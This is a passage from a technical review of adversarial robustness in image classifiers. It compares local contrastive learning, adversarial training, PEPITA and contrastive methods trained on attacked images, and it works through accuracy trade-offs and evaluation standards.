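- The experimenter reports the total computation, including the search for good settings and all the layer-by-layer runs.
- Each method has several independent runs, and the choice of settings uses held-out images instead of the test set.
- The comparison includes an ordinary network, a ten-step adversarially trained network and a good one-step method.

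The experimenter should also compare the methods at equal computation, since a method that doesn't generate attacks during training could use the computation this saves to train a larger network or train for longer. The table shows how fully existing comparisons meet the main conditions.

| Comparison | Same architecture | Same data | Same attacks | Training cost reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Yao | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
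| Wang, Ding and Wang, on one transformer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the adversarially trained versions |
| Wang, Ye and colleagues, against four standard methods | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in the main results |
| Bunzel | About half exact | No | Yes | No |
| RobustBench | No | No | Yes | No |

Pan and Yao come closest, running each method three times and using held-out images to choose the final version of each network. But all the methods they compare use adversarial training, and none of the comparisons in the table includes a local contrastive network. Their benchmark code is public, so adding a local method to it would be a natural next step. The direct tests of the Fermi-Bose machine and geometry-aware learning used small fully connected networks. These would also need adversarially trained counterparts, because results from an 18-layer convolutional network would not be a fair standard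 for them.

### Choosing between two models

Suppose that a builder has two models. Model A has 95% clean and 10% robust accuracy, and model B has 85% clean and 60% robust accuracy. If an attacker alters a share $p$ of the inputs, the models' overall accuracies are

$$A:\;0.95(1-p)+0.10p=0.95-0.85p,$$
$$B:\;0.85(1-p)+0.60p=0.85-0.25p.$$

B classifies more inputs correctly than A when $p$, the fraction of inputs attacked, is above one sixth ($0.6p>0.1$). If 5% of inputs are attacked, A classifies 90.8% correctly and B 83.8%. If half are attacked, A classifies 52.5% correctly and B 72.5%.

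In general, if B is $c$ points worse on clean inputs and $r$ points better under attack, the threshold is $c/(c+r)$. For the transformer that Wang, Ding and Wang trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 96.3% to 85.0% and raised robust accuracy from 0% to 41.2%. It therefore gives higher overall accuracy once attackers alter more than 21% of the inputs. The threshold is only 1.5% between the ordinary network on RobustBench and the current leader, but the leader is also a much larger model trained on far more data.

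Mistakes on attacked inputs are often more harmful than ordinary ones. If each is ten times as harmful, the threshold between A and B falls from 16.7% to about 2%. Measuring robustness incorrectly can also change the decision. If a better attack reduced B's robust accuracy from 60% to 40% and left A's at 10%, the threshold would rise to 25%.

The calculation assumes that the attacker cannot choose which inputs to attack. An attacker who can choose among several images needs only one that works. With five independent images, the chance that B classifies all of them correctly under attack is $0.6^5$, or about 8%, so even the better model offers little protection, and the builder would need other safeguards, such as limits on repeated attempts.

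For a local contrastive network, $r$ is unknown. If the network matched an ordinary network's clean accuracy and had any robust accuracy, it would be better than the ordinary network at every $p$. Whether it was also better than an adversarially trained network would depend on how high its robust accuracy was.

### Contrastive learning on attacked images

Combining the two approaches predates both local methods. In 2020, Kim, Tack and Hwang introduced RoCL, which needs no labels. It runs a PGD-style attack on each image to maximise the contrastive loss, making the image look unlike other views of itself. Training then uses the attacked image as an additional positive. In the same year, Jiang and colleagues introduced ACL and tried several ways to mix clean and attacked views. The most successful used one contrastive loss for a pair of clean views and another for a pair of attacked ones. RoCL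 and ACL both trained the network end to end.

A newer method, 3SAT (2025), attacks the original images instead of heavily cropped and recoloured versions. In reported results, it took about half the training time of earlier self-supervised methods and had higher robust accuracy than supervised adversarial training. None of these three methods tests locality, but they all turn a contrastive loss into a defence by including attacked images.

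Two entries on RobustBench use labels to separate classes. ClusTR trains a network to group its features into clusters, without adversarial examples, and has 91.0% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) supplements adversarial training with a loss that pulls an attacked image's representation towards its own class and away from another. Its network has 86.2% clean and 47.4% robust accuracy, compared with 87.1% and 44.0% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has a similar architecture. Separating classes seems to make adversarial training slightly more effective against attacks but, at least in these end-to-end networks, cannot replace it.

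Habibi and colleagues' oscillator network appears to be an exception, but its accuracy under a transfer attack fell below that of the best adversarially trained models.

### PEPITA

PEPITA is one of the few alternatives to backpropagation that researchers have compared with it both with and without adversarial training. Dellaferrera and Kreiman introduced it in 2022. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. The network first processes the image $x$ and computes the error $e$, the difference between its output and the correct one. It then processes an altered image, $x+Fe$, where $F$ is a fixed random matrix. The weights of each hidden layer change by

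$$\Delta W_l=-\eta\,(h_l-\tilde h_l)\,\tilde h_{l-1}^\top,$$

where $h_l$ is the layer's activation in the first pass and $\tilde h_l$ its activation in the second. No gradient passes backward, but the error from the output still reaches every layer through the altered image. PEPITA is therefore forward-only without being layer-local in the strict sense.

Tristany Farinha and colleagues found that networks trained with PEPITA were more robust than those trained with backpropagation, even without adversarial training. With adversarial training, PEPITA also gave a better balance between clean and robust accuracy. At the same clean accuracy on MNIST, accuracy under attack fell by 0.26% on average for PEPITA and by 8.05% for backpropagation.

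PEPITA's second pass may contribute to this result, because it always trains the network partly on altered images. But the alteration comes from a random matrix rather than the gradient of the loss, so in a high-dimensional image it is closer to structured noise than to an attack. The result needs the same checks as the claims about feedback alignment, including AutoAttack with exact gradients and tests on harder images than MNIST. Still, local contrastive learning needs the same kind of comparison, with each training rule tested with and without attacked images.

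### Adding attacked images to local training

The simplest version of local adversarial training would attack each image to increase the loss of the layer being trained. The attacked image would count as a positive for clean images of its class and a negative for images of other classes. Learning would remain local because the layer would still receive no error signal from later layers. The attack gradient would only have to pass back through the finished layers to the pixels.

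This would remove much of the computational advantage of training one layer at a time. The developer could no longer reuse the stored outputs of finished layers. The attack would also have to pass through one layer when training the first, two when training the second, and so on. For $L$ layers of equal size, each with as many updates as an end-to-end network would have, the attacks would take

$$\frac{1+2+\dots+L}{L}=\frac{L+1}{2}$$

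times as much computation as in end-to-end adversarial training. This is twice as much for three layers and 5.5 times as much for ten.

Perturbing the stored outputs of the previous layer directly takes less computation. But the developer would have to choose a perturbation budget for hidden representations that covers the effects of every change an attacker can make to the pixels. Because the finished layers can amplify small changes in the image, this budget might have to be large. Training against every hidden change of that size would be far stricter than necessary, because most of these changes do not correspond to any permitted image.

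The attacks would also have to start with the first layer. If that layer learned from clean images and greatly amplified some small perturbations, training later layers could not correct it. One-step attacks would limit the computation, and training a few layers together in each block would reduce the number of repeated passes. But the developer would need to check each block with PGD before freezing it, since catastrophic overfitting in an early block would be difficult to repair.

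### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training prepares a network for particular attacks, and the resulting robustness may not extend to others. Under an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, an attacker can change a single pixel value by 0.5, which is 16 times what the standard $\ell_\infty$ budget allows. Training only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks doesn't include changes this large. The FGSM-trained networks of Ismalej and colleagues had this weakness on MNIST.

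Adversarial training doesn't reliably help with ordinary image damage either. Wang, Ding and Wang tested their CIFAR-10 transformer on images with severe noise, blur and similar corruptions. The ordinary version classified 77.0% correctly and the adversarially trained one 69.6%. The adversarially trained version lost slightly less accuracy compared with clean images, 15 points against 19, but its clean accuracy was lower to begin with. The gap was larger on a corrupted version of Tiny-ImageNet, where the ordinary version scored 35.2% and the adversarially trained one 19.5%. A builder who expects bad weather or poor cameras but no attackers would be better off with the ordinary network.

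Local contrastive training does not target a particular norm or budget, so its robustness could in principle be more even across attacks than that of adversarial training. The direct tests used only FGSM and Gaussian noise, which are not enough to check this. A useful first test would evaluate the same network under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, $\ell_2$ attacks and common corruptions, and compare it with one adversarially trained network for each norm.
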